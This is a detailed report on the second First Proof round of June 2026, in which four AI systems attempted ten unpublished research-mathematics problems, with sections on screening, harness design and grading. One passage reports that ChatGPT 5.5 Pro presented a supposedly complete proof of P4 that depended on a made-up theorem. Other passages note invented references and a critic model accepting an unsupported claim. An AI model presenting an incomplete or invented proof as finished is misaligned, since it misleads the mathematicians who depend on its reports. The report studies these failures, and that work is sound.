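# The second First Proof test of AI on research mathematics, June 2026

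## What First Proof is and what it tests

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test whether AI systems can prove statements from current research whose proofs have never appeared in print or online. *First Proof Second Batch*, by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), reported the results of the second round on 10 June 2026. Four AI systems worked on ten problems, and about 30 anonymous specialists graded the 39 answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six problems, or seven if it gets credit for one it lost to a technical fault. A problem counted as solved if the project's editors judged the proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

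### Proofs, lemmas and research-level problems

A proof is an argument that leads from facts mathematicians already accept to a new statement, in steps that a reader can check one at a time. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, even when the statement is true. A theorem is a statement that has a proof, and a lemma is a theorem proved mainly for use in a bigger proof. When First Proof began in February 2026, its founders took most of their questions from lemmas in larger unpublished works. Many of these lemmas were too small to publish on their own, according to the founding paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

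"Research-level" describes where a problem comes from more than how hard it is. The problem came up in somebody's work, and nobody could look up the answer. One of the ten problems in the second batch, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, concerns several weights that add up to 1. Each weight has its own coin, which lands heads with probability p, and the total is the sum of the weights whose coins land heads. On average, the total is p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance that the total is at least p is itself always at least p, whatever the weights are.

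Anyone who has taken a first course in probability can understand the question, but its authors have only a partial answer. They proved that the inequality holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They think it may hold up to 1/3, but suspect that proving this would be about as hard as settling a conjecture open for almost 40 years. Other problems in the batch were far easier for their authors, who reported spending anywhere from a few hours to four or five months on a problem.

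### Models, tokens, harnesses and hallucinations

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. When outside programs use a model, AI companies charge by the token. Current models write out a lot of working before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

Nothing in this process guarantees that the text is true. A hallucination is a made-up fact, theorem or reference presented as real in a model's output. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the project's leaders, described an example in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). When she asked about questions close to her own research, the reply sometimes attributed the answer to a paper of hers that did not exist. She caught the error only because the paper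 was supposedly her own, and most people can't check a reference that way. Hallucinations do more damage in a proof than in ordinary conversation, because an argument that relies on an invented theorem may prove nothing.

One remedy is a harness, a program that calls one or more language models many times to propose a proof, look for mistakes in it and try to repair them. The model that does the reasoning inside a harness is called its base model. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, another of the project's leaders, said in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that a harness makes the AI persist. Without one, a model may respond that the problem is too hard or hallucinate a solution. The term is new to many mathematicians. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, an account of the workshop where contributors wrote problems for the second batch, Gilbert recalls having to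 ask what a harness was.

Three of the four systems tested in June were harnesses from universities. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's public model, given a single prompt for each problem. The distinction isn't sharp, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is itself an opaque package of several models, according to Scientific American.

### Why the founders wanted another test

Many mathematics tests for AI existed when First Proof started, and most used contest problems. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system performed at silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and claims that AI had "solved" mathematics followed. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner who wrote the founding paper with ten others, told the Harvard Gazette that the group wanted to push back on those claims. Research problems, unlike contest problems, are not guaranteed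 to have a short solution that a well-trained teenager can find in an afternoon.

Harder tests existed, but they tended to check only the final answer. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, and each one ends in a number or a formula so that a computer can grade it. RealMath, which draws its questions from recent papers, works in a similar way. But a wrong argument can still produce a correct answer, and mathematicians need the argument. In the founding paper, Abouzaid and colleagues also point out that companies can easily train models on questions of this form by automatically rewarding correct answers. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its account of its attempts at the February problems, OpenAI also contrasts those problems with short-answer mathematics and concedes that correctness is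 hard to establish without expert review.

Training data is another problem. If the answer to a question is already on the internet, a model may have absorbed it, and a good score would then show memory. The founders also worried that a question that looks new may have an old answer in a different mathematical language. Current systems are very good at searching the literature and at translating between such languages, so it is hard to tell solving from searching. The founders therefore used questions that a mathematician had met and solved in the course of research, but whose solutions had never been posted online, presented in a talk or otherwise made public. This prevents a model from copying the answer itself, but a proof of something similar may still have been published. Problem 2 of the second batch, for example, was a deliberate variation on a theorem that the problem's author had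 already published.

The last complaint was about who reports the results. Abouzaid said that the much-praised demonstrations of AI in mathematics did not match his own experience, and that many came from people with a stake in the outcome. Companies sometimes pay mathematicians around $5,000 for a test problem. The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that he turned down one such invitation in April 2025 because he thought the effort should be public and independent. FrontierMath illustrates this concern. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's role in funding that test became public only when the company announced its record score on it, and that Epoch AI later acknowledged it should have been more open.

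Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who was on the UCLA team that entered the second batch, criticized the evidence more broadly in a 2026 lecture. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary in *FrontierMath Erdős*, he objected, among other things, that companies announce their successes but not their failures, that they often don't disclose the cost, and that outsiders can't tell how much human experts helped. On 20 May 2026, three weeks before the First Proof results, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The result was real and impressive, but Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements of this kind "a numerator without a denominator," because they give no success rate unless readers also know how many other problems the company tried.

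For its second batch, First Proof fixed ten problems in advance, ran every system itself and published the failures alongside the successes. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. That may be a little generous, because *IMProofBench*, an earlier test by Johannes Schmitt and colleagues, has 39 private problems that call for full proofs, and each problem's author grades the answers. (Schmitt and several of those colleagues later built ProofCouncil.) First Proof differs more clearly in its openness, since it releases the problems, the human and AI proofs, the referees' reports and the logs, while outsiders can't inspect *IMProofBench*'s private problems.

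Because First Proof makes its problems public, each one can be used only once. The founders estimated that a typical mathematician might come up with a few suitable questions a year. In February they declined to call their ten questions a benchmark, partly because ten was too few. They did call the June test a benchmark, though it also had ten questions. The controls and grading had improved a great deal, but with so few problems, a difference of one between two systems doesn't mean much.

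### The organizers and their money

Abouzaid conceived the project with Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, and they then invited Williams and Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, to help develop it, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The four edited the second batch. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is when the whole mass of dough ferments before the baker divides it into loaves.

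The organizers cared about the result from the start. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to regain control of a narrative that tech companies were spinning, and in February Hairer dismissed the idea of AI replacing mathematicians as "complete nonsense." Abouzaid gave a more practical motive in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He wants to be able to tell young people what the field will look like in a few years, which requires finding out what the systems can do. Readers who suspect the organizers of wanting AI to fail can at least check the published proofs and reports and dispute the grades.

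The February round had no funding. For the second round, the organizers set up the First Proof Foundation, a tax-exempt US non-profit corporation. Grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs with support from the trading firm XTX Markets. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing hosted the meeting where contributors wrote problems, and Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications hosted the grading.

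The Foundation also asked for money from the companies whose systems it was considering testing. Anthropic and OpenAI donated with no conditions attached, and a grant from Google.org was pending in June. Only OpenAI entered a system. Under the Foundation's rules, the company gifts go toward creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including a modest sum of research funding for each referee. None of the money may pay the editors or the board of directors. In an October press release, First Proof (2026) stated the rule more broadly, limiting the gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI to "scientific and outreach activities."

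OpenAI's gift could help pay the people who graded OpenAI's model, which is awkward for a project that grew partly out of distrust of company-funded testing. Some of the contributors also found it awkward, and Gilbert compares it to drug companies sponsoring the trials of their own drugs. There were safeguards, however. The referees did not know which system had produced which answer, and the problem authors had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. First Proof also disclosed the gifts alongside the results, whereas the FrontierMath affair was mostly about concealment.

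### The last stage of research

The organizers claim to test only one part of mathematical research, proving. Williams divides research into parts by analogy with experimental science. A scientist picks a big question, designs an experiment that could answer it, then runs it and analyzes the results. Similarly, a mathematician picks a big question, builds a framework that breaks it into smaller, more tractable ones, then answers those and proves the answers correct. First Proof gives AI systems problems for which a human has already done everything but the proof.

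The founding paper illustrates how much "the rest" can include with the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman settled in the early 2000s. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a kind of dynamics that describes how such objects change. A test in the style of First Proof would give no credit for either contribution. Williams told Johnson that people imagine mathematicians pulling conjectures out of a box and trying to prove them. Somebody has to decide what goes in the box, and many questions aren't worth pursuing. Her example was a geologist asking for the average color of a rock on Earth.

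The restriction is practical. Specialists can agree on whether a proof is correct, but there is no standard way to grade a question, and in June Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure the ability to produce good ones. So the test doesn't measure whether AI can do the earlier parts of research. The Harvard Gazette reported in February that these were beyond AI's reach, which was probably too strong even then. Gilbert reports that at the problem-writing workshop, a junior mathematician gave some models several recent papers and asked for follow-up questions, and one was good enough that answering it would make a paper. Srivastava told Moskowitz about a colleague who had generated 100 questions with AI over a few months and found one of them really good. These are anecdotes, and in Srivastava's example a person still had to find the good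 question among the 100.

Even in the proving stage, the systems had help that a working mathematician doesn't get. Every problem had a known solution of at most eight pages, so all of them could be solved. Four of the ten gave the result and required only a proof, whereas a researcher often doesn't know in advance whether a statement is true.

### Timeline of the second batch

The second batch took just under three months from the call for entrants to publication. The dates below come from Abouzaid and colleagues, except the webinar dates, which come from Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026).

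| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | First Proof announces the second batch and invites teams to enter |
| April | Contributors meet at the Simons Institute to write problems |
| 14 April | Deadline for interested teams to make contact |
| 23–30 April | Problem authors try out the candidate problems on public AI models |
| 28 May | First Proof settles on four systems; they may use only models that are public by this date |
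| 28 May–1 June | First Proof runs the systems, with a limit of 24 hours each |
| 3 June | The four editors introduce the project in a public webinar |
| 4–5 June | Referees meet at Harvard to grade the answers |
| 8 June | Grading ends |
| 10 June | First Proof publishes the results and presents them in a second webinar |

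## How the ten problems were chosen and screened

In March 2026 First Proof invited mathematicians to contribute problems that they had solved but not published. The main condition in First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) was that the proof be at most eight pages long. The limit had been five pages in February, and it rose to twelve for October, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The organizers also approached people directly, mostly in the United States for logistical reasons. They wanted problems that need a "nonstandard insight," in the words of Abouzaid and colleagues, so they did not seek a typical sample of the lemmas in research papers, many of which need patience but no particular insight.

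### What the authors had to supply and promise

Each author submitted the problem, a complete proof with accurate references, and a pre-registered statement written for mathematicians in general. The statement covered what was new in the argument, how the proof went and how hard the problem was, for instance how long it had taken to solve. Pre-registration is a practice from experimental science, where researchers write down what they expect before they collect data. Here it kept authors from deciding afterwards that a problem had been easy just because an AI had solved it.

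Most authors described how hard their problems would be for people. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang of the University of Michigan, who wrote the eighth problem (P8), also estimated the chances for AI. They thought a sufficiently advanced system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40–50% chance of verifying the construction properly. None of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for P8.

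Authors could not discuss their problems with any AI system before First Proof announced them, except under "zero data retention," an arrangement in which the provider keeps no record of what users send. Gilbert, one of the contributors, says participants at the problem-writing workshop were advised to take this precaution. If an author checked a proof with an ordinary chatbot, the company that ran it could store the proof and perhaps train on it. Both this rule and the authors' pledge not to work for AI companies relied on trust.

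The pledge did not cover universities, although three of the four systems came from them. Mathematicians at ETH Zurich wrote P3 and a mathematician at UCLA wrote P7, and both universities had a team in the test. The results show no sign of a leak. All four systems solved P7. Only ProofCouncil, the entry from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, solved P3, but its proof lacked the connection to an older conjecture on which the mathematicians who wrote the problem had built their own proof.

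### The April screening

The contributors prepared about 20 problems, by Gilbert's count. Before choosing among them, First Proof wanted to know whether a language model could understand each question, whether a standard method would answer it, and whether a published proof already came close enough to settle it. From 23 to 30 April, the contributors tried their problems on public models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the "high" and "xhigh" settings, which make a model reason longer, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each attempt had a limit of 30 minutes, and First Proof paid for the tokens.

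Gilbert describes contributors rewording their questions to get the most out of the models. They also read the models' reasoning to see whether a failed attempt had been on the right track or was "a random walk off into intellectual oblivion." One contributor found that the models could solve his problem once he phrased it well. This makes the failures on the final ten better evidence of the models' limits, since a badly worded question can make any model look weak.

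First Proof dropped two problems at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature. For the other, a search with a language model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem.

Because of zero data retention, the models did not search the web. Gilbert reports that they made up references, but that their proofs seemed more likely to be correct without web access. She compares this to telling students to stay out of the library for a couple of weeks and try the problem themselves. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) noticed something similar in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, where they ran GPT models on 200 conjectures from recent papers. With web search on, some of the answers read more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem, so they turned it off for later attempts. But one purpose of the screening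 was to find out whether a nearby proof existed, and a model that can't search is a poor tool for that, especially since the systems in the June test could download papers.

The same rule excluded GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model, from the screening because it was not available with zero data retention. In February the organizers had screened with GPT-5.2 Pro. The second batch was therefore better protected against leaks, but its screen was weaker relative to the models the public could use at the time.

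### The final ten

A human expert suggested by the problem's author then refereed each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised their proofs in response. This check was lighter than the later one for the AI answers, which each had two or three referees.

The organizers chose ten problems for the benchmark, balancing them by field, location, and the authors' estimates of difficulty and novelty. They kept a smaller set for an informal public experiment that began on 17 June. Gilbert's own problem, which mixed probability and graph theory, went into the public set. In April the models had struggled with one step in the discrete part of its proof, but over the following weeks OpenAI announced so many results in combinatorics that models seemed likely to manage this step too. Gilbert gives this as the reason her problem was moved, though it is not among the official criteria.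 If she is right, the organizers were also guessing what AI would be able to do by the end of May, and the final ten were probably a little harder for AI than they would have been if chosen on the April screening alone.

The last column of the table summarizes the difficulty estimates in the pre-registered statements.

| Problem | Field | Authors | Authors' estimate of human time or level |
|---|---|---|---|
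| P1 | Computability theory | Dariusz Kalociński, Theodore Slaman | Several days, but not weeks |
| P2 | Discrete geometry | Richard Schwartz | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows his earlier proof; possibly years for someone who doesn't |
| P3 | Discrete probability | Aleksa Milojević, Benny Sudakov | No time given; their partial answer is "a nice note," while a full one may be extremely hard |
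| P4 | Metric geometry | Larry Guth | About two weeks, at a third of his working time |
| P5 | Stochastic partial differential equations | Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly, Lorenzo Zambotti | Four to five weeks, with the right mix of people |
| P6 | Lattice theory | Joshua Greene, Duncan McCoy | Four to five months, spread over 2020 and 2023 |
| P7 | Combinatorial topology | Sucharit Sarkar | Three to four hours, mostly spent trying to prove the wrong answer |
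| P8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Sam Payne, Jidong Wang | No time given; within reach of an advanced graduate student in the area |
| P9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Sylvie Corteel, John Lentfer | No time given; the proof is "not too long" for someone who knows a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work |
| P10 | Von Neumann algebras | Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the subfield |

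Every problem except P3 has at least one author at an American university. The problems come from varied fields, but they don't reflect the mix of fields in which mathematicians publish. Jenne and colleagues collected 1,924 open conjectures from recent papers, and most came from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. None of First Proof's ten problems is labeled number theory, so a system's ability in that field would not have affected its score.

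The difficulty estimates are hard to compare because some are given in hours of work, some in calendar time and some as a level of training. They also depend heavily on what the solver already knows. P1 took its authors several days, but one referee remarked that an expert who knew certain papers well could do it in a few hours. Human time can also include work that the AI systems never had to do, such as finding the statement to prove. Greene and McCoy spent the summer of 2020 on a related conjecture and only realized in 2023 that they could prove the stronger result that became P6.

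The authors' estimates of human difficulty poorly predicted which problems would be hard for AI. Guth's two weeks on P4 at a third of his time come to less than a week of full-time work, yet no system made substantial progress on it. P6 took its authors months, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. The organizers balanced the problems by human difficulty, as best the authors could judge it, but the resulting set was not balanced by difficulty for AI.

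### What the screening does to the score

None of the screening models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) solved any of the final ten problems, so ProofCouncil's score of six out of ten is a success rate on problems those models had already failed to solve. The screening excluded any lemma that GPT-5.5 could prove in 20 minutes, even if it was typical of research.

The screening makes the score lower than it would have been on an unscreened set, though the two discarded problems can't account for much of the difference. If ProofCouncil had solved both of them and 60% of the other 18 or so candidates, its success rate over the whole pool would have been about 64%. The request for a nonstandard insight probably mattered more, because it discouraged authors from sending routine lemmas, though nobody knows how many they held back.

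Other features of the selection made the problems easier than ordinary research. Each had a short proof and a statement that fits on about a page, while many lemmas in real papers make sense only after 30 pages of definitions. So six out of ten is not an estimate of the share of ordinary research lemmas that AI could prove in June. The share was probably higher for short, self-contained lemmas, but the test provides no evidence about the rest. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include the whole team behind the UCLA harness, makes the general point that a benchmark result can't by itself establish research ability outside the benchmark.

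The screening also affected the four systems unequally. Momus, the harness from Princeton, runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was one of the screening models, so its base model had already failed all ten problems in April. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the authors had not been able to try. Momus solved only P7, but technical faults also hurt its run, so it is hard to say how much the screening lowered its score. Comparisons between Momus and the other systems should still allow for this disadvantage.

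GPT-5.5 Pro's score is informative largely because the model was not available for the screening in April. In June it solved five of the ten problems with a single prompt per problem. If it had done the same in April, First Proof might have thrown out those five, and the model would have started from close to zero on their replacements.

A failed attempt in April did not prove that a model couldn't solve a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not solve P7 within 30 minutes, but Momus solved it with the same base model and more time. Language models also give different answers on different tries, so this kind of screen removes problems that a model solves reliably but lets through some that it solves occasionally.

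An alternative is to draw problems at random. Jenne and colleagues did this in their October study, taking one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers. Their GPT models, all newer than those in the June test, proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Of these, 84% passed a review by the same models, or answers to a little over half of the 200 conjectures. No human experts checked the answers, so this figure isn't comparable with First Proof's.

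The random sample also shows why screening is useful. In the first two rounds of attempts, about 60% of the counterexamples that survived review would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some relied on careless wording. For one conjecture in number theory, a model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample, and whoever posed the conjecture had very likely forgotten to exclude it. First Proof had already reworded its questions and watched several models attempt them, which should catch most slips of this kind. Random sampling gives a better picture of the conjectures that mathematicians write down, but some of the successes will depend on mistakes in the wording.

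### What "unseen" guarantees

First Proof could rule out published proofs of the exact statement, but almost every research problem is related to earlier published work. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, treat contamination (the overlap between a test problem and earlier work) as a spectrum. At one end, the full solution is in the training data and the model reproduces it. Toward the other end, the model applies or recombines known results, which can be good research. They say it can be hard to tell where a particular solution falls.

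The screening removed problems whose answers followed quickly from a known result, but kept problems whose proofs could be adapted from a known proof. One of these was P2, the variation on Schwartz's earlier theorem. Schwartz worded it so that a system could not simply cite that theorem and would have to find its own proof or translate his into a different setting. The three systems that solved P2 translated his proof.

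Whether such a translation should count depends on what the test is for. Mathematicians often adapt one another's proofs, and somebody who wants a lemma proved may not care where the idea came from. Scientific American reports that the models were particularly good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques in new places. In one case, a system carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had noticed but found too tedious to pursue. This is useful work, and it would be odd to disqualify it. But a solution to P2 is much weaker evidence that AI can come up with a new idea than a solution to a problem with no close relative.

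Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not clearly harder than the others but tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas of the proof. That fits P4, where Guth's argument depends on a new way to tell apart two similar problems. It fits P10 less well, because a similar argument was already in print. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and his co-author, Zhiyuan Yang, describe their proof of P10 as an analogue, for von Neumann algebras, of a 2024 argument about groups. Several steps of the 2024 argument don't work unchanged in the new setting, and no system adapted it correctly.

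## The four AI systems and how they were run

In February anyone could post an answer to First Proof's problems, and it was often hard to tell how much of the answer a person had written. For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves and accepted only systems whose code outsiders could later inspect.

### The entry rules

Each system had to be a program that sends requests to AI models, and those models had to be publicly available by 28 May 2026. The program had to take in all ten problems and return its answers within 24 hours, without human input. Abouzaid and colleagues call this solving the problems "in one shot," but the program could call its models many times and revise its own drafts. The rules set no limit on tokens, but the program had to log them, and First Proof had to be free to publish the code, answers and logs on 10 June.

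Entries also had to perform at least roughly as well as the best public models did with a single prompt. A public model given one prompt per problem counted as a system, and OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro this way.

The rule about public models excluded some of the strongest mathematical AI of the time. Castelvecchi names Google's Aletheia, a system designed specifically for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had not released. OpenAI's internal models were ineligible for the same reason. According to Moskowitz, the organizers turned down offers to test cutting-edge internal models. Williams said that a project meant as a public service to mathematicians needs to test what the public can use, though according to a footnote in the official report, those models are available to mathematicians "given sufficient funding." The rule also suited the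 project's emphasis on openness, since outsiders can't rerun a company's internal model.

The drawback is that the test didn't measure the best AI available in June. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who has run informal AI benchmarks of his own, told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing internal models from the three big labs take part, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is." The gap may have been large, since Scientific American reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models in February. Aletheia also came first, ahead of Princeton's Momus, on 30 contest-style problems in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The June scores are best read as what a mathematician with a generous budget could have got from AI at the end of May.

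### One run from start to finish

First Proof ran the systems itself, using code that each team had packaged to run unattended on a rented cloud computer. For each run, it started a fresh machine in its own Amazon account and copied over the team's code and a file containing the ten problems. It then started the program inside a Docker container, a package that holds a program and the other software it needs. A fairly ordinary machine, with eight virtual processors, 64 GB of memory and no graphics chips, was enough because the language models ran on their companies' own servers.

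The program inside the container could send requests to the models and fetch a limited range of other material, such as PDFs of papers. Only the First Proof operator's computer could connect to the machine from outside. The systems could still consult the literature with this limited internet access. ProofCouncil, for instance, also used the web search built into GPT-5.5 Pro.

When the program finished, or after 24 hours, First Proof copied the answers and logs and shut the machine down. Each answer had to be a separate document in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. It could run to 12 pages, four more than the human proofs. First Proof tried to repair small formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling.

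To help a system secretly, a mathematician would have had to see the problems, prove one within a day and get the proof into the output. First Proof controlled the input file, and the teams could not log in to the machine. A program could in principle have sent the problems to a person outside, but readers could check the published code for such a request. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed," which seems fair.

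Some uncertainty remains because the problems passed through the AI companies' servers during the run, and First Proof could log the replies but not see what happened inside the servers. This matters most for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI was both a contestant and the owner of the servers. But the model averaged under 40 minutes per problem, which is very little time for a person to notice a request and prove a research lemma by hand.

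Publishing the logs also helps readers interpret the scores. Jiang and colleagues argue in their survey that evaluations should cover the whole workflow, including the model, tools, resources and any human intervention, because reporting only a success rate can hide all of these. First Proof recorded most of what they ask for.

The runs were not entirely uniform. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to P6 came from a separate retry, while ProofCouncil had no answer to P6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The official report doesn't explain the difference.

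First Proof labeled the systems A to D. For example, "5A" is ProofCouncil's answer to P5. The three harnesses worked on several problems at once, but ChatGPT's time is the sum of its separate replies.

| System | Team | Base model | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro | A writer and a critic, with advice from other models on request | 22.9 hours |
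| B: UCLA harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | A harness around a single base model | 23.1 hours |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | One prompt per problem, no harness | 5.8 hours, not counting P6 |
| D: Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Parallel solvers and graders, with doubtful steps tested separately (as of February) | 7.8 hours |

### ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and its single prompt

Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI supplied a six-sentence prompt, which First Proof sent with each problem at the model's highest reasoning setting. The prompt's instructions are to write a complete and rigorous proof, organized into lemmas and theorems, with a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved."

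That instruction gives the model no way to report that it couldn't find a proof. On P4, which no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro returned a supposedly complete proof that depended on a made-up theorem. ProofCouncil, which used the same base model but was prompted to list remaining gaps, clearly presented its P4 answer as partial. One pair of answers can't establish that the wording of the prompt made the difference. Still, if OpenAI had asked for partial results when a full proof was out of reach, some of the wrong answers might have been easier to recognize.

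This model is closely related to GPT-5.5, which solved none of the ten problems in the April screening. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats that model's results as strong proxies for those of the Pro version, yet the Pro version solved five of the problems in June. The comparison is rough because other conditions also differed, including a 30-minute limit in April. But it suggests that whatever OpenAI adds to make the Pro version makes a considerable difference, even without a harness.

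### How ProofCouncil drafts, checks and stops

Some press reports call ProofCouncil "IMProofBench," after the benchmark that several of its developers built earlier. In *IMProofBench*, models attempt research problems with Python, web search and SageMath, a free computer algebra program. ProofCouncil has similar tools. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design and includes the prompts.

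The system works in rounds. One call to GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof, another criticizes it, and the program passes the criticism to the writer for the next round. The writer maintains three files: the answer, a bibliography and a notebook. The notebook is for calculations, ideas and dead ends, so that the writer can resume its work in a later round.

The critic's instructions are to act as a strict referee, go through the answer paragraph by paragraph and look up the results it cites. It must also reject any answer that breaks First Proof's formatting rules. The critic normally keeps a record of earlier drafts, which helps it check whether the writer has dealt with previous objections. But that history can bias its judgment, so the program replaces the critic with a fresh one every three rounds.

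The writer can also ask for two kinds of help, each at most once per round:

- **The council** consists of GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model receives the files and a specific question, and replies without seeing what the others wrote. The prompt asks for new approaches, related literature or ways to break up the problem, in no more than about 600 words.
- **The compute worker** is a coding agent that runs GPT-5.5. It can spend about an hour on a heavy calculation or download papers and search them.

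The council's role was closer to improving ChatGPT's answers than to vetting them, though Castelvecchi mentions both. The critic did the vetting, and a proof never needed the council's approval.

ProofCouncil finishes early only if the writer declares the answer complete, the current critic agrees, and a new critic then accepts it without seeing the writer's comments on the draft. Otherwise it continues until it reaches its limit on rounds, money or time.

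On P10, the critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted a version of the proof in seven rounds, and each time an extra critic that had not seen them rejected it. The human referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete.

The safeguard failed on P8, where a critic accepted a proof whose central claim did not appear in the papers the proof cited. Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro that answer alone, and the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions when given the human proof, which a critic in a real run never has. When given the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim had no proof.

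On P3, by contrast, the critic rejected every draft, but the referees passed the final answer with minor revisions. Schmitt and colleagues count this as a failure of the critic, though the rejections were arguably right. The critic was instructed to accept only a full solution, and even the mathematicians who posed the problem have only a partial answer.

According to the team's account of the official run, GPT-5.5 Pro gave the council's most useful advice, on P3, P5 and P10. Claude suggested a correct direction on P3 and made useful comments on P5, while Gemini supplied some analogies on P3 and helped confirm the approach to P5. The compute worker was used most on five of the harder problems, where it searched the literature and sometimes found counterexamples to claims in the drafts. The team did not run ProofCouncil on the ten problems without its council, so it is not known whether it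 would have solved fewer. GPT-5.5 Pro was also the writer and the critic, so ProofCouncil relied more on it than on the other two companies' models.

### Practice on mathematicians' open problems

Before the test, the ETH team asked every member of the university's mathematics department for open problems to try on an AI system. Researchers elsewhere sent some too. Schmitt told Castelvecchi that 30 problems arrived within days. The team added three public problems from the collection of Paul Erdős's questions. It used GPT-5.5 Pro to check that the researchers' problems were self-contained and correctly stated.

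The team tried three problems one at a time, then ran three sets of ten. Execution errors affected three problems in the first set. Between runs, the team fixed bugs and made small changes to the prompts. For the last set, it raised the maximum number of rounds from 10 to 200, which in practice let the system work until the 24-hour limit. Much of this tuning was ordinary engineering, but it may have helped as much as any clever prompt, given how technical faults hurt Momus in June.

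The researchers who had sent the problems reviewed 21 of the answers. Their judgments were:

| Judgment | Answers |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not fully checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem than the one intended | 2 |

The reviewers reported no false proofs among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem. Misreadings, which occurred on two problems, are harder to guard against because the critic works from the same reading of the question as the writer. First Proof's April screening, which checked that a language model could understand each question, may have reduced this risk in the June test.

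Five complete solutions out of 21 practice problems is a much lower rate than six out of ten. But the practice problems were open, so some may have no reasonable solution, and the earlier practice runs stopped after ten rounds. Schmitt and colleagues also caution that these results don't measure a single fixed version of ProofCouncil, because the team was changing the system as it went.

One open question ProofCouncil worked on was Erdős problem 539, which concerns sets of n different positive integers. For every pair a and b in the set, you divide a by the greatest common divisor of a and b, then count the different results. The problem asks how small that count can be. The published bounds put the minimum between roughly n^(1/2) and n^(2/3). ProofCouncil proved that the count can be as low as n^(1/2) times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n, so the correct exponent is 1/2.

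The proof replaces each integer with the list of exponents in its prime factorization. Dividing by the greatest common divisor then becomes subtracting one list from another and changing any negative entries to zero. The first construction, whose size is set by a number W, has about W³ lists but only about W² different results, which gives the old exponent of 2/3. ProofCouncil found a step that combines copies of a construction in a higher dimension. If the old construction has W^a lists and W^b different results, up to constant factors, the new one has W^(2a+1) lists and W^(2b) different results. Repeating the step lowers the exponent b/a from 2/3 to 4/7, 8/15, 16/31 and so on, approaching 1/2.

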